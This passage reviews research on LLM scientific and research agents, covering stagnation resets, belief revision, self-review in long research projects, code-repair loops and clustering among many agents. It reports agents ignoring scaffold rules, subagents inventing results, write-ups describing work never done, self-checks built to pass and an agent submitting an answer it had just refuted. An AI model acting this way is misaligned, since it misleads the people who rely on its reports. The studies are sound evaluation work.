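Scheduled resets remain common. *Discovering Heuristics with Large Language Models (LLMs) for Mixed-Integer Programs* (2025) uses FunSearch's four-hour rule unchanged. Yan and colleagues object that a schedule ignores how the search is going. It can interrupt an island that is improving, and it delays the reset of a stuck one, by two hours on average if the stall begins at a random point in a four-hour interval. FunSearch reduces such interruptions by sparing the better half of the islands, but as a result it never resets the leading island, however long it has been stuck.

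Several newer systems intervene only when progress stalls. *Evo-B&B* (2026) resets an island after a set number of rounds without improvement. It keeps the island's best program and adds the best program overall and two strong, behaviorally different programs from other islands. *TIDE* (2026) first moves material between islands when progress stops, and resets only after a long stall.

Cai and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for multi-day agents, after their stall detector failed to trigger in most early runs. The cost of a step varied sixfold between runs of the same task, so no single spending threshold suited them all. Tiny improvements kept restarting the detector's waiting period in runs that were making no real progress. A waiting period long enough to ignore noise, such as 20% of the budget, delayed the first reset too much.

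PACEvolve's trigger avoids some of this because it counts generations regardless of the resources each one uses, and because a tiny improvement barely moves the average. If a run makes no progress from the start, its average falls from the initial value of 1 to below the threshold in 43 generations, about 4% of the budget. But a run that closes just over 0.1% of the remaining gap in every generation never triggers a return, even though its error after 1,000 generations would still be more than a third of its starting value.

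Direct comparisons are scarce. Cai and colleagues tried both a trigger and a fixed schedule during development. On the three tasks with at least three runs using the trigger, the two-round schedule outscored it by 41.0 to 21.3 on AHC014, 135.5 to 126.7 on p150, and 89.1 to 80.2 on p171. On AHC014 and p171, the trigger did badly mainly because it never fired, so the comparison there is largely between resetting and not resetting. That shows this detector was poor, but it can't settle whether a good one would beat a schedule.

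Yan and colleagues did not test a version of PACEvolve that backtracks on a schedule. *AdaEvolve* (2026) comes a little closer to testing the timing. Its system adds a new island when all the existing ones stall. Over three runs each, it averaged 0.718 on a signal-processing task, compared with 0.551 for a fixed two islands and 0.609 for a fixed five. But the fixed versions never added an island, so this comparison doesn't show whether the timing matters either.

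When progress stops, a separate model in that system studies the failed attempts and suggests a specific new method, such as a numerical optimizer for arranging circles in a square. Removing these suggestions hurt even more, lowering the signal-processing score to 0.548. Cai and colleagues saw no benefit from telling agents to try something different, perhaps because their instruction didn't name an alternative.

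A fair test of timing would keep everything else the same, including the number of resets and what each one discards. Until someone runs it, combining a stagnation trigger with a fixed reset interval seems sensible, because the search will still reset at the end of the interval if the trigger never fires. *L2G-SR* (2026), another equation-finding system, has both a stagnation window of 8 generations and a reset interval of 50.

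## Scientific agents that keep a hypothesis against the evidence

In program search, a grader decides which programs are kept, so the model's beliefs about them matter less. An agent that has to identify an unknown compound usually gets no score as it works, so it must decide what each result means and whether its current explanation still holds. If it keeps a wrong explanation, that explanation stays in its context and influences the next experiment.

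In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. In four of them, the agent mainly carries out a known procedure: simulating molecules, building model surfaces for catalysis research, training a program to predict material properties, or operating an atomic force microscope. In a fifth, it must search under a budget for a way to make a molecule from purchasable ingredients. In the other three, it must form and test hypotheses to work out a molecule's structure from its spectra, identify the ions in a small sample by adding reagents, or infer a hidden network of resistors from measurements between pairs of points.

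The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all from 2024 or 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Each model ran in two simple scaffolds. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool requests as one stream of text. In the other, it requests tools through a structured format. Both scaffolds append every result to the history and allow 20 to 40 model calls per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 built the catalysis surfaces correctly every time but solved the hardest ion problems in only 28% of runs with ReAct and 22% with the other.

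### Labelling the steps

To study the reasoning itself, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of the ReAct traces (records of everything an agent wrote and received). The labels were hypothesis, test, evidence, judgement, update and commitment. In a second pass, the model linked related steps, such as a test and the evidence it produced. A program then searched the linked steps for certain patterns.

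| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent never revised a hypothesis | 71% |
| It gathered evidence and didn't use it | 68% |
| It stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 53% |
| It revised a hypothesis after a refutation | 26% |
| It tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

The 68% is the share of traces in which the agent left at least one result unused, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. The labelling rules count every tool output as evidence, even a list of files. That may be why the rate was higher in the procedural domains (82%) than in the hypothesis-driven ones (60%). A longer run also gives an agent more chances to leave something unused. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved the most tasks and made the most tool calls, left evidence unused in 81% of its traces, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B.

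The labelling model also had instructions to omit a link when it was unsure, and evidence counts as unused when its link is missing. Three experts agreed with 95.7% of the labels and links they checked in 25 traces. But they were checking what the model had written down, so their agreement is probably weak evidence about links it had missed.

The 71% has an innocent explanation in some cases, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. The lack of testing is harder to excuse. In the hypothesis-driven domains, 63% of traces contained an untested claim, and at most 10% showed several independent tests of one hypothesis. Revision after a refutation varied a lot by model: 41% of traces for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 21% for GPT-4o and 13% for GPT-OSS-120B. (A passage in the paper's appendix gives 4% and 1% for the first two, but only the higher figures fit the overall 26%.)

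### A directory taken for a file

In one annotated trace, GPT-4o had to run a simulation of silicon in LAMMPS, a program that computes the motion of atoms. The simulation needed a file describing the forces between the atoms. GPT-4o listed the contents of the folder where such files were kept, saw an entry called SW, and put that path in its script, but SW was itself a folder. After three error messages and several rewrites, LAMMPS reported that it had lost all eight atoms. The agent suggested that it had heated the silicon too fast or not let it settle, and set out to adjust the heating rate. According to the annotations, it stated six hypotheses in the run and never revised any of them.

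By the time the atoms disappeared, though, the script pointed to a file inside the directory. The agent had corrected the path without writing that its earlier belief was wrong. The labels depend on what an agent writes, so they can count a belief as unrevised when the agent corrected it without saying so. The heating-rate explanation is the clearer failure, because the agent guessed it from one error message, planned its next changes around it, and did not revise it in the remaining 15 messages.

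An agent can ignore evidence without building on a bad claim. In another trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 requested the molecules that matched a chemical formula and received 20 candidates, including the right one, but then guessed structures one by one without going through the list. This wasted a useful result but added nothing false to the context. The heating-rate guess, however, entered the context and became a premise for the next version of the script. Only this kind of failure is a self-reinforcing loop. The percentages in the table don't separate the two kinds, so they can't show how often an unrevised claim led to further mistakes.

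An agent can also recognize that the evidence contradicts its hypothesis and then keep the hypothesis anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had proposed that an unknown compound was an isopropyl ester. A simulated spectrum of the proposed ester showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed three. The agent wrote that the compound therefore wasn't an isopropyl ester. Two messages later it submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer, arguing that simulations are only approximate.

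### Starting from another run's history

Ríos-García and colleagues also tested whether agents would get better results from a better history. They ran each task 15 times and stored the traces. For tasks that agents had solved in 20 to 80% of those runs, they started new runs with part of a stored trace in the conversation, as if the agent had just produced it. Some new runs began with the first one or two steps of the trace, and others with all but the last one or two. The scaffold repeated the tool calls in those steps so that the files and samples matched the conversation.

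In the procedural task of predicting material properties, giving an agent one or two steps from a successful run was enough to raise its success rate. Steps from a failed run had little effect, and the rate stayed at 40% or more. In identifying molecules and ions, the agent improved only when given nearly all the steps from a successful run. Nearly all the steps from a failed run cut its success rate to 12% or less.

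A nearly complete successful trace contains most of the answer, so the gain from it is not very informative. The damage from failed traces is more interesting, and it fits the running-sum experiment, in which wrong answers in the history made new ones more likely. The procedural task may have been safer because a faulty script tends to produce an error message, whereas no such message appears when a colour change in a test tube contradicts the agent's theory.

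But the running-sum experiment changed only the text, while this one also recreated the failed run's situation. If that run had used up most of the unknown solution, the new agent had little left to test. Pakhomov and colleagues found that a mistake left in a file or database can do harm even after someone removes it from the history, and a used-up sample could cause harm in the same way. An experiment could separate the two effects by keeping the failed run's files and samples but clearing its conversation, as fork-and-flush does with programming tasks.

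The paper also reports that unreliability compounds over repeated trials. On the molecule and ion tasks, the chance that every trial succeeds falls below 5% within four to six trials. No trial uses another's output, so this compounding isn't a feedback loop. Even without feedback, an agent that succeeds half the time has about a 3% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

### Reversing the data

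Newer models also resist evidence, at least when it contradicts something they already know. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) took 18 multiple-choice questions about data from individual cells and made two kinds of changes to the data files. One version removed the evidence for the correct answer, and a second changed the data to support a different option. For example, one question asks which gene marks endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in a human tendon. The answer is PECAM1, and the second version swapped its values with those of another gene, PAX7, in every cell.

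In the main results, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. When the data pointed to a different answer, 61% of runs followed the data and 30% kept the original answer. When the evidence was missing, only 35% of runs reported that the data couldn't settle the question, and 84% of those gave the original answer anyway, partly because the test forced a choice. Adding an option for insufficient data more than halved the credit that Claude Code agents got for the original answer, without lowering their accuracy on intact data.

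Keeping an answer against the data can be reasonable. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that PECAM1 is the marker, and thinks there is a 5% chance that a file has its labels swapped. If the file favours PAX7, the odds for PECAM1 become

99 × 0.05 / 0.95 = 5.2,

so the agent should still be about 84% sure of PECAM1. It should then report the conflict, however, and most of the runs that kept the original answer didn't mention one. Agents also followed the data only slightly more often, in 67% of runs, when the reversal looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types.

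Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten of the questions with meaningless codes, so that the agents couldn't rely on what they already knew about the genes. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, while accuracy with the original data barely changed. The share of runs in which the agents followed reversed data rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could therefore analyse the data, but often didn't base their answers on the analysis when the gene names were familiar.

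Each version of the data went to a fresh run, so any conflict was between the agent's knowledge from training and new evidence. The test doesn't show whether an agent would give up a claim it had made earlier.

Guessing games can show whether a model runs tests that could refute its hypothesis. Suppose the hidden rule is "three increasing numbers" and the player knows that 2, 4, 6 fits. A player who believes the rule is "even numbers going up by two" can keep testing triples like 8, 10, 12 and will always be told that they fit. Testing 1, 2, 3 would expose the mistake, because it fits the hidden rule but not the player's. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) measured how often models' tests refuted their current hypothesis in such games. The rates ranged from 18% for Llama 4 Maverick to 59% for GPT-OSS-20B, and reasoning models generally did better. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) also found that recent models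 with longer reasoning were less biased towards confirming tests. GPT-OSS-120B reached 53% in *FALSIFYBENCH*, yet it revised a hypothesis after a refutation in only 13% of its laboratory traces. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that a model that tests well in a game may not do so in a long task with many tools.

An agent that gives up a wrong theory may still not find the right one. *ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in an invented world and taught them that every visible object is a separate individual. In fact, several objects can be a single individual that acts through each of them in turn. When nobody supplied the right concepts, agents rejected the lesson in 46% of runs, averaged over eleven models, but none worked out that several objects were the same individual.

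### A register of beliefs

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) tries to make revision part of the agent's procedure. Its Hypothesis Evolution Protocol gives the agent tools to record each hypothesis with a probability that it is true. The agent can change that probability only by attaching a piece of evidence and a reason. It can mark a hypothesis "supported" only at 0.8 or above and "refuted" only at 0.2 or below, and it must give a reason to shelve a hypothesis between those values. The log keeps every change, so a person can later check why the agent dropped an idea.

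In one example, the agent lowers its probability for a hypothesis from 0.35 to 0.16 after new evidence. The odds fall from 0.54 to 0.19, so the agent has treated the result as about 2.8 times as likely if the hypothesis is false as if it is true. The agent chooses the new probability itself; the software doesn't calculate it. For simulations and analyses, the agent also certifies that the result is trustworthy. The log therefore makes misjudgements easier to find but doesn't prevent them.

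In the test tasks, agents had to work out which crystal structures a fixed simulation model favors for a family of compounds, and why. Under the protocol, GPT-5.5 abandoned plausible ideas. It lowered the probability of a textbook explanation based on electron structure from 0.50 to 0.14, and that of a revised version from 0.58 to 0.18. Takahara and Mizoguchi compared the protocol with a planning agent that had the same model and computing tools, running each three times. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and recorded no changes of belief. With the protocol, a belief update followed the evidence 78% of the time.

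That comparison was almost certain to favour the protocol, because using one of its tools automatically counted as updating a belief and the planning agent had no such tool. An agent could also revise its beliefs without recording the change. Takahara and Mizoguchi didn't compare how often the two agents reached correct conclusions.

The protocol may also allow a self-reinforcing loop. An agent can merge hypotheses that already have evidence into a new one, and these merged hypotheses started with an average probability of 0.81, just above the threshold for "supported". Across three tasks, every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi note that the agent may have chosen its high starting values well, or may not have tested those hypotheses hard enough. In the second case, the agent would be relying on its earlier verdicts in place of new evidence.

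### Model or scaffold

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds alone can't repair these habits. In their statistical analysis of task success, the models' reasoning ability accounts for 41.4% of the explained variation and the choice of scaffold for 1.5%. These shares depend on which models and scaffolds are compared. The models ranged from GPT-4o to the much more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the two scaffolds ran nearly the same loop. The researchers acknowledge that their scores show only what minimal scaffolds can achieve. They didn't test planners, written summaries or teams of agents.

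The choice of scaffold also made a large difference in some cases, despite the small average effect. GPT-OSS-120B never built a correct catalysis surface in ReAct but always did with structured tool requests, and on property prediction it went from 0% to 80%. It made output format errors in 41% of its traces. The statistical analysis gives each scaffold one effect shared by all three models, so it can't represent a scaffold that greatly helps one model and does little for the others.

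Fixing the output format doesn't make an agent better at weighing evidence. But all the traces with labelled hypotheses came from ReAct, so the labels can't show whether agents weigh evidence differently under another scaffold. Experts also marked 773 traces from both scaffolds by hand for behaviors such as validation and faulty reasoning, and most of these behaviors varied more between models than between scaffolds.

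Takahara and Mizoguchi partly agree with this. They say that structure helps agents carry out and document the cycle of testing and revision, but doesn't replace a capable model. Under their protocol, GPT-5.5 proposed an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run, compared with 4.0 for the older GPT-4.1. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and carried out computations, but never attached the results to any of the hypotheses. Their study mainly measured what agents wrote down as they worked, while the other study mainly measured whether agents solved the task.

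Two other studies tested whether more elaborate scaffolds improve results. Li, Zheng and colleagues gave five models a scaffold that keeps rival explanations and favours tests that could refute one. The number of runs without any experimental intervention fell from 18 of 39 to 5 of 39. But the agents made only 0.26 more of the world's 18 possible discoveries per run, which could be chance. Two other scaffolds, one for self-critique and one for evolving a set of explanations, did no better. With the basic scaffold, the models ranged from 0.6 discoveries for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 6.7 for Claude Opus 5. Claude Fable 5.1, run in Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code, averaged 7.6 over all conditions and sometimes found part of the replacement theory, but both the model and the scaffold were different, so their effects can't be separated.

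Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, required an agent running on GLM-4.7 to write down a hypothesis and a numerical prediction before each experiment, then compare the prediction with the result. The agent wrote a program for finding patterns in DNA that outperformed a standard tool. Smith then ran a preregistered test that removed parts of the method. Seven of ten versions of the loop failed to beat the best of repeated one-shot attempts by the same model. The full method did worse than this baseline and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The best version showed the model only the problem, the required format and its last attempt. The test covered only one model and one problem, and the programs could be ranked by score regardless of what the agent believed.

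So far, there is better evidence that scaffolds can make agents test more than that they help agents reach the right explanation. All these scaffolds also leave the same model to interpret the results. Ríos-García and colleagues propose training models on how they reason as well as on their answers. *Failing to Falsify* gives some support for this. Its fine-tuned models tested with less bias in one guessing game, and the improvement carried over to another game and to other reasoning tasks. However, each test in a guessing game returns a plain yes or no, while an agent reading a spectrum first has to work out what the result means.

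## Self-review in two six-day research projects and in code repair

Agents can misjudge their own results, so many research systems use another model call to review the work. The reviewer may start with an empty context and instructions to be strict, but it is still a language model, often the same one that did the work. The review helps only if it finds the real problem and the agent then acts on it.

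In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observed both steps in two long projects. They used what they call a shadow evaluation, in which an agent works on the main question of a paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors grade the result as if it were a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

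The two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The first was whether changes to a language model's weights can control its personality traits separately. The second was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a model that predicts from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in OpenClaw for six days, including a one-day extension, with GPUs, web access and $3,000 for model use. It could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools and to a subagent that was given only the PDF and a NeurIPS review form.

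The authors gave the personality paper a 2 and the detector paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents did the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing GPU machines without help. The main agent caught all five cases in which subagents invented or misreported results, so these models could check a factual claim. They were much worse at judging whether the project was worth continuing.

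### Settled within ten hours

The personality agent planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours. It tried the first, saw some positive results, and stopped exploring after five hours. The detector agent tested six approaches in small experiments and had rejected them all by hour 14, with more than 100 hours left before its original deadline. It then changed the goal and argued that no such detector could exist. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach afterwards.

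Under the scaffold's rules, an agent was not supposed to start writing before hour 48 unless a subagent judged that it had explored enough, so a model could lift the limit. Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents acknowledged the rules on exploration early on and later ignored them.

The personality agent's paper scored 3 out of 10 in its first review, and the agent then ran the stronger experiments the reviewer had demanded. One of them overturned the paper's main claim. The detector agent went through ten rounds of review and revision, and each ended in a "weak reject". Both agents mostly answered the serious objections by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. The caveats then drew criticism. One of the human graders called the personality paper "dense and heavily hedged", and the agent's own final review complained about a 40-line block of hedging.

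The two agents spent $1,130 and $1,235, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, so neither was short of money.

### Good criticism, little change

The AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human graders. Viet Nguyen, who graded the detector paper, objected that a few failed signals can't show that no signal works. The agent made the same objection about its six hand-designed statistics in its final self-review. Both the human and the AI reviewer of the other paper noticed that the agent had picked the personality traits by hand. But the AI reviewers listed such points among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all about the same weight.

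The agents also favoured the most positive reviewer. One of the outside tools, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, while the other tools and the subagent gave far more negative reviews. Both agents cited the recommendation to accept in their final reports. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) likewise warns against relying on this tool alone.

The stricter critics are hard to evaluate. The subagent never recommended acceptance, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. The subagent's verdicts were also milder than the human ones, and "weak reject" may have suggested that a few more edits would be enough.

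Repeated crashes in OpenClaw provided an accidental test of resets. After each crash, the scaffold cleared the session and pointed the agent back to its project files. This happened 14 times in the detector run and five times in the other, and neither agent found a new direction. Unlike in fork-and-flush, a single agent returned to files that recorded its earlier decisions, and it had no score to show that another direction was better.

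The researchers disagree about the underlying cause. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* gives a lack of creativity and "epistemic lock-in" as rival explanations. The task may also have contributed, because it required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure.

### A different model, then newer ones

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. If the agent stopped early, another GPT-5.6 Sol call reviewed the PDF, and the scaffold restarted the agent with the review. This agent found a dataset with a real shift, whereas the earlier agents had relied mostly on artificial ones. But it also ran underpowered experiments and contributed nothing new, and its reviewer kept rejecting the drafts. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars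 for writing. Unlike the first two agents, it might have done better with more money.

The evidence covers only two questions. The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The core team is also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and it discloses this as a possible bias. Stronger models have appeared since. The team plans to repeat the evaluations but doesn't seem to have published a repeat yet.

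The closest later test is *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 science papers, whose authors set the direction and the requirements. Whenever an agent ended its session, the scaffold relaunched it to assess its own work, up to five times. None of the 135 follow-ups met every requirement, and 114 failed a check for honesty, often because they described work the agent had never done. The standard was strict, since one failed item was enough to fail a follow-up. Newer models did much better on honesty. GPT-6 Astra passed that check on 11 of its 15 follow-ups and Claude Opus 4.8 on none, but GPT-6 Astra was also the grader.

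Lee and colleagues read the logs behind 64 of the papers. In 58 they found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently, and in 34 that it had noticed an unmet requirement and continued without fixing it. They drew the 64 from a pool of 105 papers, exactly the number seven agents would produce, so the sample may leave out the two newest agents, although Lee and colleagues describe it as covering all nine.

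In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to run four kinds of model at two sizes but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that the experiments were complete, using the schedule instead of the plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs finished, and the agent trusted that number in its later reviews. The program had the same omission as the agent's schedule, so its count was not the external check it appeared to be.

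### Fixing code that works

Code repair is easier to grade than a research paper because tests can check whether a program works. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) had models search for bugs in C++ programs from programming contests, using 40 programs for each of 20 problems. The prompt states that the program may or may not contain bugs. The model either rewrites the whole file or fixes the single most important bug, and the result becomes the input for the next pass. Hidden tests check whether each version works, but the model sees neither the test results nor its earlier edits.

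The damage rate is the chance that one pass breaks a working program, and the repair rate is the chance that one pass fixes a broken one. These are the rates for programs that worked at the start, with the temperature at 0:

| Model and type of edit | Damage rate | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one bug at a time | 0.293 | 0.062 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole file | 0.165 | 0.040 |
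| Qwen2.5-7B, one bug at a time | 0.424 | 0.041 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whole file | 0.099 | 0.016 |

All these programs worked at first, so the repair rate here measures how often the model fixed code it had broken itself. For programs that were wrong from the start, Qwen's repair rate with single edits was only 0.004.

If Qwen's two rates in the third row applied to every program on every pass, the share of working programs would settle at

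0.041 / (0.041 + 0.424) = 0.09.

If all the programs worked at the start, 58% would still work after one pass and about 13% after five. Real runs differ because many stop changing once the model reports no bugs or proposes an edit that has no effect. The repair rate is also sometimes higher than the damage rate. When Gemini rewrote whole files that began with bugs, its repair rate was 0.101 and its damage rate was 0.073.

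With some programs, the model made a change, reversed it on the next pass, and then made it again. In one example, Gemini removed a "+ 1" from a length calculation and then put it back. Both times, the explanation it gave supported the opposite edit. Single edits produced more of these cycles than whole-file rewrites. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model may be able to write a given program correctly in only one way. It could use that version when rewriting the whole file, but would treat differences from it as bugs when editing someone else's version piece by piece.

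To study the cause, the researchers compared Qwen's internal activity on programs it confidently judged buggy with its activity on programs it confidently judged clean. Subtracting this difference during the loop stopped all editing, so every working program kept working and no broken one got fixed. Adding it made Qwen claim to find a bug in a program that only prints "Hello, World!". This is good evidence that an internal signal for "this looks buggy" drives the edits, but it doesn't explain why working code triggers the signal. Turning the signal down also made Qwen less willing to edit without making it better at recognizing bugs. The running-sum explanation, that a model makes more mistakes after reading its own mistakes, can't be the main one here because the prompt contains no history.

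Both models are small and old, and the programs are short, so the exact rates won't carry over to current coding agents. But deployed agents face the same situation. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, point out that these agents will receive reports of bugs that someone has already fixed, and should then leave the code alone.

### Letting a test find the fault

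Repair works better when a failing test starts it. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) sent failed programs back to the model, and all four models solved more of the 50 contest problems. The gains ranged from 2 percentage points (one problem) to 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Part of the advantage is automatic, because a loop that returns only failing programs can't break one that already passes. The score on those tests therefore can't fall.

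*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) provides a fairer comparison, because both of its methods could damage correct work. The task was to repair formal specifications, such as logic formulas and planning problems, that a model had written. When a model diagnosed the faults, the repairs broke 11.8% of the correct specifications, and broke more specifications than they fixed. When a deterministic program diagnosed the faults, the repairs broke only 1.3% of the correct ones. On the planning problems, the model's self-review found more of the real faults but also reported many false ones. It fixed 159 specifications and broke 254, while the deterministic method fixed 104 and broke 12.

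### Reports in place of results

An agent can also judge an experiment from another agent's report. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper with six agents that shared one folder. Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments. Three of the four attempts failed.

The agents that evaluated experiments and wrote papers often declared success when the results were plainly bad. Trehan and Chopra attribute this to the agents reading reports written during the experiments instead of the raw logs.

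In one attempt, Claude Code rebuilt an existing system called Dreamer, which learns to act by imagining the outcomes of its actions, and accidentally gave it zeros in place of its rewards. Part of the system then had nothing to learn from, and the later plots and measurements were meaningless. This time the evaluating agent caught the failure, because the rebuilt system scored 95% below published results from outside the project.

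Trehan and Chopra recommend evaluating the raw data with a program, or at least telling the evaluating model to read the logs and ignore the summaries. They also had Claude Code log the decisions and file changes from each session but leave out any "next steps". Leaving these out fits the suspicion that the plans in a compaction summary keep an agent on its old path, but they ran no controlled test of this remedy or any of their others.

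The fourth attempt started as a method for detecting jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safety training. When the method failed, an agent turned the project into a study of why. The detector agent had similarly fallen back on reporting a negative result, but this paper was one of 48 accepted from 254 submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference for AI-written work. People had noticed degenerate outputs that the agents missed, and had toned down the claims. One of the three AI reviewers still gave the paper the top score and saw no significant weaknesses, while the human reviewer gave it a 4 and criticized its narrow scope and simple comparisons.

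### A critic from another company

A critic from the same family as the model it reviews may share that model's blind spots or favour its kind of work. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research by agents, found some sign of this when two models graded the same work. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed on almost all the papers by GPT-6 Astra, but Opus was more lenient than Sol towards work by Claude models.

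*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a system in which GPT-6.1 Sol does the research and two other models criticize it. Before Sol settles on a question, GPT-6 Astra criticizes its five best candidates without seeing which one Sol prefers. After the first draft, Claude Opus 5.5 reruns the study from its records and writes a review. In all five runs, Astra's comments changed how the study made comparisons and measurements, and Opus found problems of interpretation that Sol then fixed.

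So these agents did act on criticism. Fujimura had no version with a same-model critic for comparison, so the timing of the reviews could explain the difference. The first critique arrived when changing the design took almost no work, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations got their reviews after they had committed to a direction. The final review left the agent two hours to respond, enough to correct an interpretation but hardly enough to start again.

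## Many research agents at once: 37,802 ideas and 936 studies

When hundreds of agents work in one field, most of them run on the same few models. Agents that share a model start with the same preferences, so they can end up with similar ideas even without feedback. If they also read one another's work, they can create a feedback loop by reinforcing whatever the first few agents chose.

Agents that share a model's preference can agree about as often as agents that follow each other's choices. Suppose each agent picks one of two kinds of project. If the model picks the first kind 80% of the time and the agents never communicate, two agents match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If the model has no preference but each agent follows the balance of earlier choices, as in Pólya's urn, two agents match with probability 0.67. Isolating the agents would leave the 0.68 unchanged but reduce the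 0.67 to 0.5. Comparing several groups would also help tell the two causes apart, because early luck would lead different groups to different projects if agents follow earlier choices.

### Ideas from agents that never met

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) compares ideas from AI systems with human papers. The first version, from May 2026, covered 37,802 ideas from four agent frameworks and six models. The revised version covers 219,655 ideas from five frameworks and five models, in 155 research areas from pancreatic cancer to supply chains.

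Each run started from five related papers. The simplest framework generated an idea with a single model call. The other four (AI Scientist, ResearchAgent, Agent Laboratory and Co-Scientist) could also search for more papers and refined their ideas through self-criticism, staged checks, discussion between agents or a tournament. All the prompts called for novel ideas. No run had access to another run's ideas, so the study can detect shared preferences but not a loop between runs.

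Tang and Yang used an embedding model to place every idea and paper in a common space, then measured cosine distances. They also checked how many of the next year's most common keywords the ideas covered. Since the ideas had no citations, Tang and Yang averaged the citation counts, adjusted for area and year, of the 20 human papers most similar to each idea.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
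|---|---|---|
| Average distance between two ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Next year's common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The human papers in the first row are the starting papers, and those in the other rows are later papers that cite at least one starting paper.

The differences are consistent across most fields, but the comparison probably exaggerates them. An idea that combines five papers tends to lie nearer the middle of its area than any one of the five, which brings the AI ideas closer together. A later human paper may cite a starting paper only in passing and be about something else. The citation score is the weakest measure, since its correlation with real citations among human papers was only 0.155. All five frameworks also scored between 0.411 and 0.427, which is hard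 to reconcile with an overall average of 0.387.

Feedback inside a run seems to have had little effect on variety. Ideas from the single-call framework were 0.546 apart on average, and the averages for the other four frameworks ranged from 0.541 to 0.570. Agent Laboratory, where several agents discuss each proposal, produced the ideas furthest from the starting papers (0.382, compared with 0.265 for a single call), but its ideas were also the most similar to one another (0.541).

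About 90% of the ideas used a method absent from the five starting papers, but only 10.5% addressed a new research question. GPT-5.4, the only large commercial model in the study, produced the narrowest range of ideas (0.518). It was also the only model whose citation score matched that of human papers, so a narrower range didn't necessarily mean worse ideas.

### A community of 936 agents

From 19 August to 12 November 2026, agents from 35 laboratories did research on alphaXiv, a platform for discussing preprints. People chose the models, broad themes and budgets, and the agents chose the hypotheses and ran the experiments. The agents published 936 studies and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created. They could read one another's work, so a loop between agents was possible.

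Times Higher Education reports that 20% of the agents' studies introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 89% of recent human preprints. The agents covered a similar range of topics, but without human direction they concentrated on small open-weight models and minor variants of existing benchmarks.

Nobody seems to have run the same agents in isolation for comparison, so the cause of the clustering is unclear. The agents may have copied one another or started with the same preferences. They may also have picked small models because their budgets didn't allow large ones. Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) reports that agents preferred to cite work from their own group, which suggests that reading one another's work had some influence.

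The gap between 20% and 89% may also partly reflect what gets published. Each agent typically led one study from start to finish, and the community valued negative results as much as positive ones. A human researcher whose project turns into a minor benchmark variant may never post it.

The agents did better on rigour. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) gives the scores from a blind comparison in which two AI judges rated 202 agent papers and comparable human ones out of 10:

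| Criterion | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

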